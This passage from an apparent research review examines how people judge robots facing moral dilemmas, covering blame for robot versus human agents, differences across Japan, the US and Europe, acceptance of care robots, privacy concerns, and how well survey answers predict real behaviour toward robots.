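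These findings do not give designers a reliable rule about how a robot should look. In Malle and Scheutz's first experiment, people were more lenient towards a mechanical robot that sacrificed someone, while Laakasuo's participants were harsher towards one. The studies differed in their dilemmas, their pictures and whether they asked about blame or the morality of the decision.

### When to expect a difference

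Small changes to the mine story can remove the difference in blame. In Malle and Scheutz's first experiment, the difference disappeared when participants read about directing the train "toward the single miner" instead of switching it onto the side rail. Emphasising the victim may make it harder to excuse anyone, though the experiment did not test why the wording mattered.

Scheutz and Malle's draft describes another version, in which hitting the lone miner slows the train, so the agent uses his death to save the others. Among 199 people, 36 per cent said it was wrong to switch and 16 per cent said it was wrong to do nothing. Average blame was 41.6 for switching and 21.5 for doing nothing. Neither result differed between human and robot, but with so few people, the experiment had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of average size.

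When the same participants then judged the other agent, their standards shifted. Only 14 per cent of those who judged the human first said it was wrong for him to do nothing, compared with 35 per cent of those who had already judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle speculate that once people have a machine in mind, they see doing nothing as "passive machine behavior" and expect better from a human.

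Descriptions of what a robot thinks can also affect how people judge it. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* initially found different patterns in people's judgements of humans and robots. After the researchers removed wording about mental states and clarified the question about responsibility, participants praised both humans and robots more for good consequences than for bad ones.

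People are less likely to blame a robot and a person differently when one of them has plainly broken a rule. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied situations that involve both humans and autonomous machines. People blamed whoever broke a norm more than whoever followed it, and it made no difference whether the human or the machine broke it. When they blamed one party more, they blamed the other less. The mine story is different because both options are terrible, so either choice is easier to excuse.

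Research on accidents is less consistent. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash, and another in which people judged the automated crash more harshly.

People sometimes expect a robot to act differently from a person. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments (3,752 participants in total) about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. Participants approved more of a robot that saved one innocent victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. According to Laakasuo, they judged a human lifeguard no more harshly for one choice than for the other. Chen and Xie also cite research on sharing scarce resources, in which people were more likely to prefer fairness over the greatest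 total benefit when an AI made the decision. Neither result fits the idea that people simply want machines to save as many lives as possible.

In both the rescue and the robot nurse cases, people seem to allow a human professional more discretion than a robot, at least when the choice goes against someone who has done nothing wrong. Designers should therefore be most careful about copying human rules that rely on professional judgement, such as those on when a nurse may override a refusal. It is probably safer to copy a rule that leaves little room for judgement, such as one against reading a patient's letters.

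None of these experiments compared a human carer with a robot outside a bathroom door. If the results from the mine scenario apply there, people would give similar answers about whether each should go in. But if the man inside died because the carer waited too long, his daughter might forgive the carer for panicking, yet blame a robot for the same delay.

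## Do judgements differ between countries, ages and people who need care?

Most of the people who judged the repair robot in the mine were American, so people elsewhere may judge it differently. Only a few studies have asked people in different countries or groups what a machine should do, or how much they blame it. Most comparisons measure only general acceptance, such as how comfortable people feel with robots.

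### The mine dilemma in Japan

Komatsu and colleagues made three predictions before testing the mine story in Japan. They expected fewer Japanese than American participants to reject the robot as a target of moral judgement, because many writers claim that people in Japan see robots as helpers similar to humans. They expected Japanese participants to be more willing to let a robot sacrifice someone than to let a human do so, and Americans to make no such distinction. They also expected people in both countries to blame a robot more than a human for doing nothing. Blame depends on how people reason about causes and intentions, which seems to vary less between cultures than norms do.

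The prediction about permission is based on "relational mobility", or how easily people can leave relationships and form others. It is low in Japan, where people tend to keep the same relationships for life. This may make people there more reluctant to sacrifice one person for several, presumably because they would have to go on living among the victim's friends, whereas a robot has no such relationships to lose.

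In the first experiment, the team compared answers from 503 Japanese adults, recruited online, with earlier American results. In the second, they gave people in both countries a new story. The repairman or robot can stop the runaway train by opening a chute that drops coal onto the track, but a miner will fall through it and die. After excluding anyone who rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement, the team had 712 Japanese and 422 American participants.

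| Second experiment | Japan | US |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the robot as a target of moral judgement | 18.7% | 25.1% |
| Said the robot may open the chute | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Said the human may open the chute | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Extra blame for a robot that does nothing, in standard deviations | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The results fit all three predictions fairly well. Fewer Japanese participants rejected the robot, as in the first experiment. In that experiment, 16 per cent did so, compared with 32 per cent in earlier American studies. Japanese participants also preferred intervention by the robot in both experiments. In the first, 64.7 per cent said the robot could switch the train and 54.8 per cent said the human could.

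The American result is less certain. Americans in the small 2015 study leaned the same way, which is why the first experiment found no difference between the countries. But Chen and Xie's much larger sample showed no such leaning, so Americans probably do make little distinction.

Across both countries, participants blamed the robot 23.7 points out of 100 for leaving the chute closed and the human 14.3, but blamed the two about equally for opening it. The difference for leaving it closed was not statistically significant among the Americans alone, although there was no sign that the countries differed. A follow-up analysis covered only people who had said that opening the chute was permissible and then learned that the agent had not opened it. In both countries, they blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human.

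The Japanese participants in the second experiment were students who took part as coursework. They were 21 on average and about 70 per cent were men, while the Americans were 37 on average and about half were men. Age or sex might therefore explain why Japanese participants were less willing to permit the sacrifice overall (44.7 per cent, against 55.7). These differences matter less for the comparison between robot and human, because the team randomly assigned people to the two stories within each country. The older Japanese adults in the first experiment also favoured the robot about as much as the students did.

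### Millions of choices about driverless cars

The largest comparison of countries is about driverless cars. In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website saw a car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They varied nine features of the accidents, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status.

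People most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included much of Latin America as well as France. The clusters mostly shared the same preferences but differed in how strongly they held them. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

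The visitors chose to take part, and many were young, educated men. The results therefore compare people who enjoy such a website, and they may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. Respondents also had to favour one group and could not say that the car should ignore age or status. When Bigman and Gray offered that option in a 2020 reply, most people wanted the car to treat the potential victims equally. A forced choice can show whom people would favour if the car had to discriminate, even if they don't want it to.

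The closest thing to a retest is a 2020 study in which Awad and colleagues surveyed 70,000 people in 42 countries, but its trolley dilemmas involved a human decision-maker. Komatsu and colleagues note that Japanese respondents in that study were somewhat more reluctant than Americans to sacrifice one person to save several.

### Does the East welcome robots and the West fear them?

Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots and found much messier evidence of differences between countries than writers on technology often suggest. Thomas Ramge, for example, describes robots as enemies in Europe, "servants in America, colleagues in China, and friends in Japan". But in a survey covering seven countries, Americans, not Japanese people, had the most favourable attitudes to robots. After interacting with a robot, Western participants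 generally thought better of it than Eastern participants did, though this depended on the robot and its role.

Attitudes also differed within Europe. British psychology students trusted a robot more than Italian students did, yet were less willing to use one in their future work. Older Swedes found the idea of a robot at home less intimidating than older Italians did, but worried more about privacy. A single scale from "fears robots" to "welcomes robots" would not capture either pattern.

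Lim and colleagues warn that many of the studies were small and used different robots and methods, so some of the contradictions may come from how the research was done. They want researchers to study more countries, because much of the work compares Japan with the United States. The review is mainly about attitudes and reactions to robots and offers little evidence about how people want a robot to resolve a value conflict.

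Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese people a picture of a cleaning robot about a metre long and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. The two groups were similar in age. On a scale from 1 to 7, Germans averaged 5.74 and Japanese participants 5.44, so both groups were clearly in favour.

That gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). It was one of 21 comparisons between the countries, and about one in 20 would reach significance by chance if the countries did not differ. There is stronger evidence that Japanese participants felt more threatened than Germans. They rated the physical threat from the robot at 3.27 on average, compared with 2.52 among Germans, although both averages are below the middle of the scale.

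Zeng and colleagues also used a statistical method that tries to infer causes from a single survey. Social norms and trust had the largest positive effects on acceptance in both countries. Usefulness and interest affected acceptance directly only among German participants, while trust and fear did so only among Japanese participants. These results might help a city decide what to tell residents about a new robot, but the method depends on strong assumptions about the data. An experiment that varied how useful or trustworthy the robot seemed would test these effects better.

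### National surveys, age and sex

In Eurobarometer surveys, the share of EU citizens with a positive view of robots fell from 70 per cent in 2012 to 61 per cent in 2017, though the later question also mentioned artificial intelligence. A Eurobarometer published in 2025 found that more than 60 per cent had a positive view of robots and AI at work. People are much less keen on robots as carers. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier Eurobarometer surveys in which most respondents were uncomfortable with robots providing services and companionship for older people, and an American survey in which most people said they would not want a care robot for themselves or a relative.

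*Robotic Technology in the Care of Older Persons* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) has more detailed recent figures for Switzerland. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,211 adults in June and July 2023 and asked how acceptable four uses of robots in the care of older people would be, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The last column gives the share who answered 4 or 5.

| What the robot does | Age 18–39 | Age 40–64 | Age 65+ | Men | Women | Found it acceptable |
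|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes and takes calls to family | 3.83 | 3.61 | 2.89 | 3.70 | 3.34 | 57% |
| Household chores | 3.63 | 3.21 | 2.63 | 3.49 | 2.95 | 50% |
| Gives information, such as the weather | 3.59 | 3.28 | 2.83 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 49% |
| Listens and talks as a companion | 2.72 | 2.70 | 2.31 | 2.80 | 2.43 | 29% |

Older people and women were less accepting of every use, but age, sex, education and marital status together explained only 12 per cent of the variation in acceptance of practical help and 4 per cent for companionship. Whether people thought robots would reduce the stress of caregiving explained a further 46 per cent for practical help and 36 per cent for companionship. Those two figures probably exaggerate how much usefulness matters, because the questions overlap. Someone who has just called a robot companion unacceptable is unlikely to call a robot "conversation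 partner" very useful.

A Portuguese study found the opposite pattern for age, with younger adults more afraid of robots than older ones. In *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026) analysed questionnaires from 217 people, mostly in and around Lisbon. On a five-point scale, Generation Z (aged 18 to 29) averaged 3.51 for "I find robots scary", compared with 2.72 for Generation X and 2.27 for baby boomers. Generation Z was also more opposed than the two older groups to having a robot bathe them. The generations did not differ significantly on the general statements about how useful robots are.

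The Swiss figures are better evidence about a whole population, because Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues deliberately chose whom to approach. They found most of their youngest participants on university courses in healthcare, marketing and hospitality, and some of these students may fear that robots will compete for their future jobs. The surveys also asked different questions. The Swiss survey asked about accepting a robot that does chores, while the Lisbon survey asked about finding robots scary, and someone could find a robot scary but still want it to clean. Neither survey can show whether attitudes change as people age or whether each generation keeps the views it grew up with.

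### Experience with robots

Some apparent differences between countries may be differences in experience with robots. Lim and colleagues describe a study in which French participants felt warmer towards robots and safer around them than Japanese participants did. Length of exposure to robots accounted for this difference, since people with longer exposure had more positive attitudes in both countries.

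Owners of Aibo, a robot dog, also had more positive attitudes than non-owners, whatever their nationality. However, this may be because people who already like robots are more likely to buy one. Testing whether living with a robot changes people's minds would require giving robots to people chosen at random and questioning them before and after. One study questioned people before and after they took home a small robot and played with it daily for five days, and found no compelling evidence that this changed their empathy for it.

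### People who already need care

Many studies of care robots ask healthy people to imagine being dependent. To see how much this matters, Schönmann and colleagues asked 1,273 Americans, of whom 114 said they needed nursing care, to imagine living in a nursing home. Each person read about either a human or a robot that helped them wash and brought them a glass of water, then rated from 0 to 6 how comfortable they would feel. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression results.

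| | Human helps with washing | Robot helps with washing | Human brings water | Robot brings water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who do not need care | 3.84 | 3.21 | 4.85 | 3.96 |
| People who need care | 4.82 | 4.87 | 4.86 | 4.98 |

People who did not need care were clearly less comfortable with the robot than with a human carer, while those who needed care were about equally comfortable with both. People who already depend on others for washing may be used to the loss of privacy, or may value being helped without embarrassment in front of another person. The result fits the Finnish care-home interviews by Laakasuo and colleagues, in which a few of the most dependent residents felt less threatened by a robot nurse.

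The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because only about half of the 114 people read about the robot. Nearly three quarters of the 114 were men, although most of the whole sample were women. After the team adjusted for gender and age differences in reactions to robots, the effect of needing care remained significant for the water but not for the washing. People reported their need for care by ticking "yes" to a single question, so anyone who ticked "yes" and then gave high ratings without reading carefully would have contributed to the same flat pattern. People with dementia or severe disabilities are also unlikely to be on an online survey panel.

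The study measured comfort, not judgements of what a robot should do. A woman who is happy for a robot to wash her may object as strongly as anyone else if it washes her after she refuses. People who need care might object more, since they would have to live with a robot that ignored refusals. To find out, researchers would need to give the medication stories to large groups of people who need care and people who do not.

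### Do personal values predict what people accept?

If Schwartz is right that values guide decisions across situations, people with different values should want robots to behave differently. Richards, Vythilingam and Formosa (2022), in *A principlist-based study of the ethical design and acceptability*, tested this with 268 students at an Australian university. The students answered 57 questions about their values and then judged the behaviour of four artificial agents, including a talking doll for a shy girl and an online therapist. Only some agents had a body, so the findings may not all apply to robots.

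The students' answers depended heavily on what the agent did. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated a personal assistant that could explain its recommendations at 5.51, but a doll that used data about the girl to suggest careers at 1.92. They were divided over a therapist that told the authorities, against a user's wishes, that he might be suicidal (4.23). This is one of the few cases where they did not clearly reject an agent that overrode someone's choice, probably because a life was at stake.

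The link with personal values is much less certain. Ordinary regression gave what Richards and colleagues call "ambiguous and unhelpful results", so they used decision trees, which sort people into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. In the tree for explicability (whether an agent can account for what it does), the most important values were stimulation, the security of society and care for others.

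The paper misreads its results when it says that its models explain 99.5 per cent of the students' priorities. The weights for each decision tree add up to 1 by design, so they show how much the tree relied on each value, not how well it predicted anyone's answers. A tree can also find patterns in 268 people that would not appear in the next 268. Until someone tests the trees on new participants, designers should not use a values questionnaire to set a robot's behaviour.

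### Groups against situations

Several of these studies varied both the people and the situation, so it is possible to compare the two.

| Study | What it measured | Difference between groups | Difference between situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsu and colleagues | Blame for a decision, 0–100 | 10 points between the US and Japan | 23 points between opening the chute and leaving it closed |
| Wangmo and colleagues | General acceptance, 1–5 | 1.0 between youngest and oldest, for chores | 0.9 between family calls and companionship |
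| Schönmann and colleagues | Comfort with a robot, 0–6 | 1.7 for washing and 1.0 for water, between people who do and do not need care | 0.7 between washing and water |

The agent's actions affected blame more than participants' nationality did, but age and need for care affected general acceptance at least as much as the robot's task did. Judgements of behaviour can also differ greatly between groups, as when American and Chinese participants in Li and colleagues' study disagreed about ignoring a guest's allergy.

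These comparisons depend on which groups and situations the researchers chose. Schönmann and colleagues would probably have found a larger effect of the situation if the robot had washed someone by force. Wangmo and colleagues would probably have found a smaller effect of age if they had compared people aged 40 and 50. Group averages also hide disagreement. In Japan, about half of the participants said the robot could open the chute and half said it could not, so knowing that someone is Japanese does little to predict their answer.

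### When is a difference cultural?

Countries differ in culture, but also in age, wealth, law and the number of robots on their streets. Before attributing a difference in judgements to culture, researchers need to recruit similar people in each country, or at least adjust for age, sex and education. They also need to rule out translation and response style as explanations.

Participants must also be judging the same situation. When Komatsu and colleagues asked people which of six robots they had pictured in the mine, Japanese participants chose two machine-like ones relatively more often than Americans did. Participants' factual beliefs, such as how dangerous a food allergy is, can also differ.

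Researchers then need to measure the cultural trait that supposedly causes the gap. Japanese participants in the second mine experiment trusted the robot more and thought it more capable of feeling, but neither of these predicted the differences in their moral judgements. The team did not report a measure of relational mobility, so their explanation for the Japanese results is untested. It would be more convincing if, in both countries, people with low relational mobility were more lenient towards the robot than towards the human, and if the gap between the countries shrank after adjusting for relational mobility.

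When a study compares only two countries, it is hard to tell why their judgements differ, however many people take part. Even with a thousand participants each from Japan and the United States, almost any difference between the countries could explain the result. With 30 or 40 countries, researchers could check whether judgements vary with relational mobility, wealth or experience with robots.

Another approach is to compare cultures within one country. German-speaking Switzerland often votes differently from the French- and Italian-speaking parts, but they share a national government and many laws. Wangmo and colleagues expected German speakers to be less accepting of care robots, but found no significant difference (3.19 against 3.10 out of 5). Researchers could use the same comparison to study whether people think a robot may override a refusal or report a fall.

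## Do people treat real robots as their answers suggest?

Most research on value conflicts records stated judgements, which are what people say about a robot's behaviour in a survey, interview or experiment. For example, Schönmann and colleagues asked people, with no robot present, how comfortable they would feel if a robot washed them. People may act differently once they have to pay for a robot, live with it or stand in front of it.

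Someone who approves of a robot opening the bathroom door after a fall may still not want to buy one. A woman who does buy one might switch it off after a month because it does too little, or keep using it but shout at it to get out the first time it opens the door on her. The gap between approving of a robot and intending to buy one is the easiest to study, because a single questionnaire can measure both. The gap between intention and use takes months to observe, and researchers need a real robot to compare how people respond to an imagined robot with how they respond to one in the room.

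### Approving of a car that would sacrifice its passenger

The best-known evidence on approval and intention is about driverless cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 American participants in total. In one, 76 per cent said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many lives the sacrifice would save, and was 23 per cent when it would save only one pedestrian.

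When participants imagined riding with a relative in a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more pedestrians, they still tended to call the sacrifice moral. But their median likelihood of buying the car was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if ten or twenty pedestrians died. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. A program that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car they might buy.

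Participants also did not want the law to require such sacrifices. Average support was below the middle of the scale in every scenario, and the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer is safest in a car that puts its passengers first. A participant who praised the first kind of car but preferred to buy the second was therefore not confused, and may have known exactly how much safety the moral choice would require them to give up. The surveys also compared what participants approved of with what they said they would buy, and nobody actually bought a car. Even the self-protective model attracted only lukewarm interest.

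The same pattern could arise with household robots. Li and colleagues' participants wanted their own robot to wait for instructions before giving evidence about an accident. They might still want a neighbour's robot to tell the whole truth, just as Bonnefon and colleagues' participants wanted other people to buy cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives.

Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the gap arises because the stories put participants in the passenger's seat. In one of their experiments, 300 people judged how moral two cars were and divided an imaginary £50,000 between the cars. Some read that they were the passenger, while others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. When participants considered both viewpoints, the gap disappeared, and they were more willing to buy, ride in and spend money on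 the car that saved more people.

This shows that a few words can change people's stated intentions, but it may not show what buyers would do. Martin and colleagues point out that people are pedestrians as well as passengers, but a pedestrian's safety depends on how other people's cars are programmed. Someone who buys a self-sacrificing car takes on a risk whenever she rides in it and gains almost no protection as a pedestrian. The version with both viewpoints is a good way to ask which rule should apply to every car. Buying a car is closer to the original version, because the customer in a showroom sits behind the wheel.

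### Does worry about privacy put people off?

Many people say they worry about their privacy online but give personal information away freely, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox. In 2016, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux looked for something similar with robots in an online survey of 480 Americans, most of whom had no experience with social robots.

Participants worried most about what manufacturers and other institutions would do with their data, with an average of 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. Concern about stalking, hacking and other misuse by individuals averaged 3.17, and concern about physical privacy (for example, a robot entering private rooms or using personal objects) averaged 2.22. The wording makes these figures hard to compare, because a company selling data sounds worse than a robot asking a personal question. Still, the low score for physical privacy suggests that it is not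 what most people think of first when they hear about robots and privacy.

None of these concerns had a significant effect on whether people intended to use a robot. Intentions depended mainly on how beneficial people thought robots were and on whether the people around them would encourage them to use one. The link with benefits may be weaker than it appears, because the questions about benefits and intentions overlapped so much that they narrowly failed the researchers' test of whether they measured different things.

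The same two researchers reached a different conclusion with an experiment. In *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux (2021) described an affordable companion robot called MIMO to 292 Americans. One version of MIMO complied with privacy law and stored its data locally. The other broke privacy law, was on by default, ran extra analyses of users' voices and had weaker security. Both versions could do the same things for their owners.

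The table gives the effect of each factor on people's intention to use MIMO, measured on a five-point scale, with the other factors held constant. A standardised effect is the number of standard deviations by which intention changes when a factor rises by one standard deviation.

| Factor | Change in intention | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about the invasive MIMO instead of the private one | −0.65 | −0.25 |
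| One point more social influence | +0.54 | 0.47 |
| One point more trust in the robot | +0.29 | 0.22 |
| One step better opinion of robots in general | +0.22 | 0.12 |

Making the robot invasive therefore reduced intentions about as much as a 1.2-point drop in social influence. It also mattered as much as the three-step difference between a "very negative" and a "very positive" opinion of robots. That opinion is a crude measure of usefulness, though, since someone can think well of robots and have no use for MIMO.

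The effect of privacy may be larger than the table shows. The trust questions were about whether this particular robot would act in the person's interest, and a robot that breaks privacy law probably seems less trustworthy. The analysis holds trust constant, so it leaves out any effect that privacy had through trust. However, the two versions differed in so many ways that the experiment cannot show whether people minded the voice analysis, the poor security or the lawbreaking.

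The survey and the experiment can both be right because they made different comparisons. The survey compared worried people with unworried people, and a worried person may still want a robot if she lives alone and needs help. The experiment compared a private robot with an invasive one, which is the choice a designer faces. But it also showed participants the privacy details. A shopper who has to find them in a long privacy policy may buy the invasive model without noticing that it is invasive.

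### From wanting a robot to living with one

Both MIMO and the 2016 survey measured only people's intentions, not their behaviour. To justify this, Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux cite a meta-analysis by Baruh and colleagues, which covered 166 studies of online privacy and more than 75,000 participants in 34 countries. Privacy concern was about as closely related to people's use of online services as to their intention to use them. For sharing information, however, concern was more closely related to what people intended than to what they did.

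Sharing information also seems to be the exception with robots. Stock and Hannig (2020), in *Is There a Privacy Paradox in the Workplace?*, found that people had greater privacy concerns about robots at work than about humans, but that these concerns did not match how reluctant they actually were to give information. The mismatch was especially strong for androids, robots built to look like people. People deciding whether to buy a robot have time to remember their worries, but people asked a question during a conversation have to answer straight away. Surveys may therefore be better at predicting whether people will let a robot into their home than what they will tell it.

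Privacy may have little to do with whether people keep using a robot they own. For *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (2017), Maartje de Graaf, Somaya Ben Allouch and Jan van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and asked why some people refused to use them or gave up. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to accept it at first, and useful for them to keep using it. These reasons are more mundane than the conflicts in most vignettes. A family may abandon a robot simply because it is dull, so figures on abandonment do not show how many people object to what a robot does.

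Robots on sale could provide better evidence, particularly those that let a stranger see into the home. In October 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot priced at $20,000, or $499 a month. When NEO cannot do a chore by itself, an employee can control it remotely and see through its cameras. 1X says owners must approve these sessions and can blur people in the picture and mark areas the robot may not enter.

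The maker's descriptions of its own safeguards do not show how owners use them. Orders are weak evidence too, because customers could reserve a NEO with a refundable deposit of $200. It would be far more informative to know how many owners approve a session when they are at home, how many put the bathroom off limits, and whether they relax these settings after a few months. The company that runs such a robot is well placed to collect these figures, but it has a reason to publish only the favourable ones.

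Even complete records from owners would leave out everyone who rejected the robot because of its cameras. If 95 per cent of owners allowed remote sessions, the share of the public who would allow them could still be lower. Researchers would need to ask people who considered buying the robot and decided against it.

In 2024, hackers took over several Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in the United States and shouted abuse through their speakers. ABC News in Australia reported that one owner in Minnesota put his in the garage and never turned it on again. He had presumably accepted the robot's camera when he bought it. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how people may answer questions about privacy without imagining a specific intruder.

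### From a photograph to a robot in the room

People's general opinions of a robot may change little when they meet it. In *Robots in Eldercare* (2022), Tobis, Piasek and colleagues showed a photograph of the robot TIAGo to 113 residents of six Polish care institutions, aged 77 on average. The residents rated 34 statements about robots in elder care. They then met TIAGo in group sessions of 90 to 150 minutes and rated the same statements again.

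| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | After the photograph | After meeting the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The robot should be a companion | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| The robot should be a useful device | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| The robot could reduce loneliness | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Older people are prepared to interact with a robot | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| It may tell a relative or carer about the person's behaviour or health problems | 4.2 | 4.6 |
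| It may have a lot of information about the user | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| The person should be able to switch it off, for example for privacy | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| It should call for help in an emergency | 4.9 | 4.8 |

Seven of the 34 statements showed statistically significant changes, including the first five in the table. None of the averages fell significantly, and the residents still preferred a useful device to a companion. Their answers to the photograph were a fairly accurate guide to what they thought after the meeting.

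After meeting the robot, 22.5 per cent of men and 7.8 per cent of women, about 16 people in total, were less willing for it to have a lot of information about its user. Average willingness still rose slightly because others became more willing.

The study had no comparison group that answered twice without meeting TIAGo, so some of the improvement may come from repetition or politeness towards the visitors. More importantly, the residents said the robot could tell relatives about a person's health after watching it play games, give the weather and check whether doors were locked, but they did not see it report anyone. Louis objected to a robot that would report his falls, but he might still have enjoyed watching TIAGo do these other tasks.

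*The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots* (2023), a later study by Tobis, Piasek-Skupna and colleagues, compared 48 older people at day-care centres with 53 professional carers, some of them still students. All of them had met the robot. The older people were more willing than the carers to let the robot report health problems (4.7 against 4.4), but also felt more strongly that the older person should control it (4.6 against 4.2). These answers are consistent if the older people assumed that the robot would report what they wanted it to. The questionnaire had no question about what should happen if they told it not to report a problem.

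### Doing what a robot says

People's opinions of a robot are a poor guide to whether they will obey it. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and colleagues invited 40 people to a house where a robot either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then made odd requests, such as asking them to throw away someone else's unopened post and pour orange juice over a plant. People who had seen the mistakes considered the robot less reliable and trustworthy, but this made little difference to whether they did what it asked. Their compliance depended more on the type of request, including whether they could undo its effects.

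Throwing away another person's letters creates a value conflict for the human, who must choose between cooperating with the robot and respecting someone's property. Participants might well have said in a survey that nobody should destroy post because a faulty machine suggests it. But they knew they were in an experiment and may have assumed the researchers had approved the requests. With only 40 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of the robot's mistakes.

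Paul Robinette and colleagues found even greater compliance in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and an alarm sounded. All 26 followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in. In the team's earlier experiments with a simulated building on a screen, people had been much less willing to follow a robot after it made a mistake.

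This is strong evidence that people's answers about an imagined emergency can be a poor guide to what they do in a real one. It is less clear that people followed the robot because they trusted it. Someone surrounded by smoke has little time to consider the robot's record and may follow it because nothing else seems to offer a way out. The reason may matter less to a designer than the result, because if people follow a robot they have just seen fail, saying beforehand that they would ignore it does little to protect them.

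Pusceddu and colleagues tested whether people would be more ready to follow a robot that seemed to understand human values. The participants were 17 students and researchers at Ghent University. Each sat between two robot heads and chose which of two words better described a set of pictures. The robots announced their choices, and the participant could then switch to the other word. In a separate task, one robot related pictures to human experience, for instance by saying how wonderful it is to have someone take care of you. The other commented only on how the pictures looked.

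Fourteen of the 17 participants correctly identified the first robot as the more value-aware one. They also rated it as more loyal and looked at it more while it described a picture, but they did not follow its advice more often. The paper's percentages can be used to calculate how often people changed their answers.

| Which robots disagreed with the participant | Choices | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
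| Neither | 87 | 0 |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 |
| Both | 66 | 15 |

The clearest result is that two robots together were much more persuasive than one. The comparison between the robots is based on four changed answers, so it could have detected only a very large preference. Participants also seem to have made at least their first seven choices before hearing either robot describe a picture, and so before they had any reason to prefer one.

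The task made it easy to give way, because the team had chosen pictures that both words described equally well, and participants gave up very little by changing their answers. Choosing between two labels for a picture of a family is also very different from deciding whether to break a promise or read someone's messages. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that people can see a robot as more attuned to values without giving its opinions more weight.

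### When do hypothetical choices match real ones?

Social scientists outside robotics have tested whether answers to vignettes match real decisions, with mixed results. The most encouraging test comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities once held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted in secret. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with the answers of 1,979 Swiss citizens to questions about invented applicants.

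In the real referendums, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey experiments largely reproduced this bias, even though people might have hidden it in a survey. The most accurate design showed two applicants side by side and let people accept or reject each one. On average, its estimates were within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes, even though the survey took place more than ten years after the last referendums.

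Survey answers predicted the behaviour of German employers less well. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which ones invited the applicant to the next stage. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey that didn't mention the earlier applications, and 480 employers completed it. The researchers varied the applicants' ethnic background, a sensitive subject, and whether they had dropped out of university, a less sensitive one.

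The survey results did not match the employers' real decisions well on either subject. Leaving out people who tended to give socially desirable answers, or who put little effort into the survey, did not solve the problem. This result is particularly troubling because Forster and Neugebauer questioned the same employers about almost the same documents, whereas the Swiss study compared different people at different times.

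One possible explanation is that the Swiss voters' real decision was very like a survey. They read a short description of a stranger, ticked a box and did not have to deal with the applicant afterwards. An employer who invites someone to an interview has to spend time on it, and has other real applicants to consider. If this is right, vignettes should work best for decisions that people make on paper, with few consequences for themselves.

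An experiment with mice suggests that people may also misjudge how they would act when they can see the victims. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets told participants that five mice in a cage were about to receive an electric shock. Pressing a button would direct the shock to a single mouse in another cage. No mouse received a shock. About 84 per cent of participants pressed the button, while 66 per cent of another group, given a hypothetical version, said they would. The participants' answers to traditional moral dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

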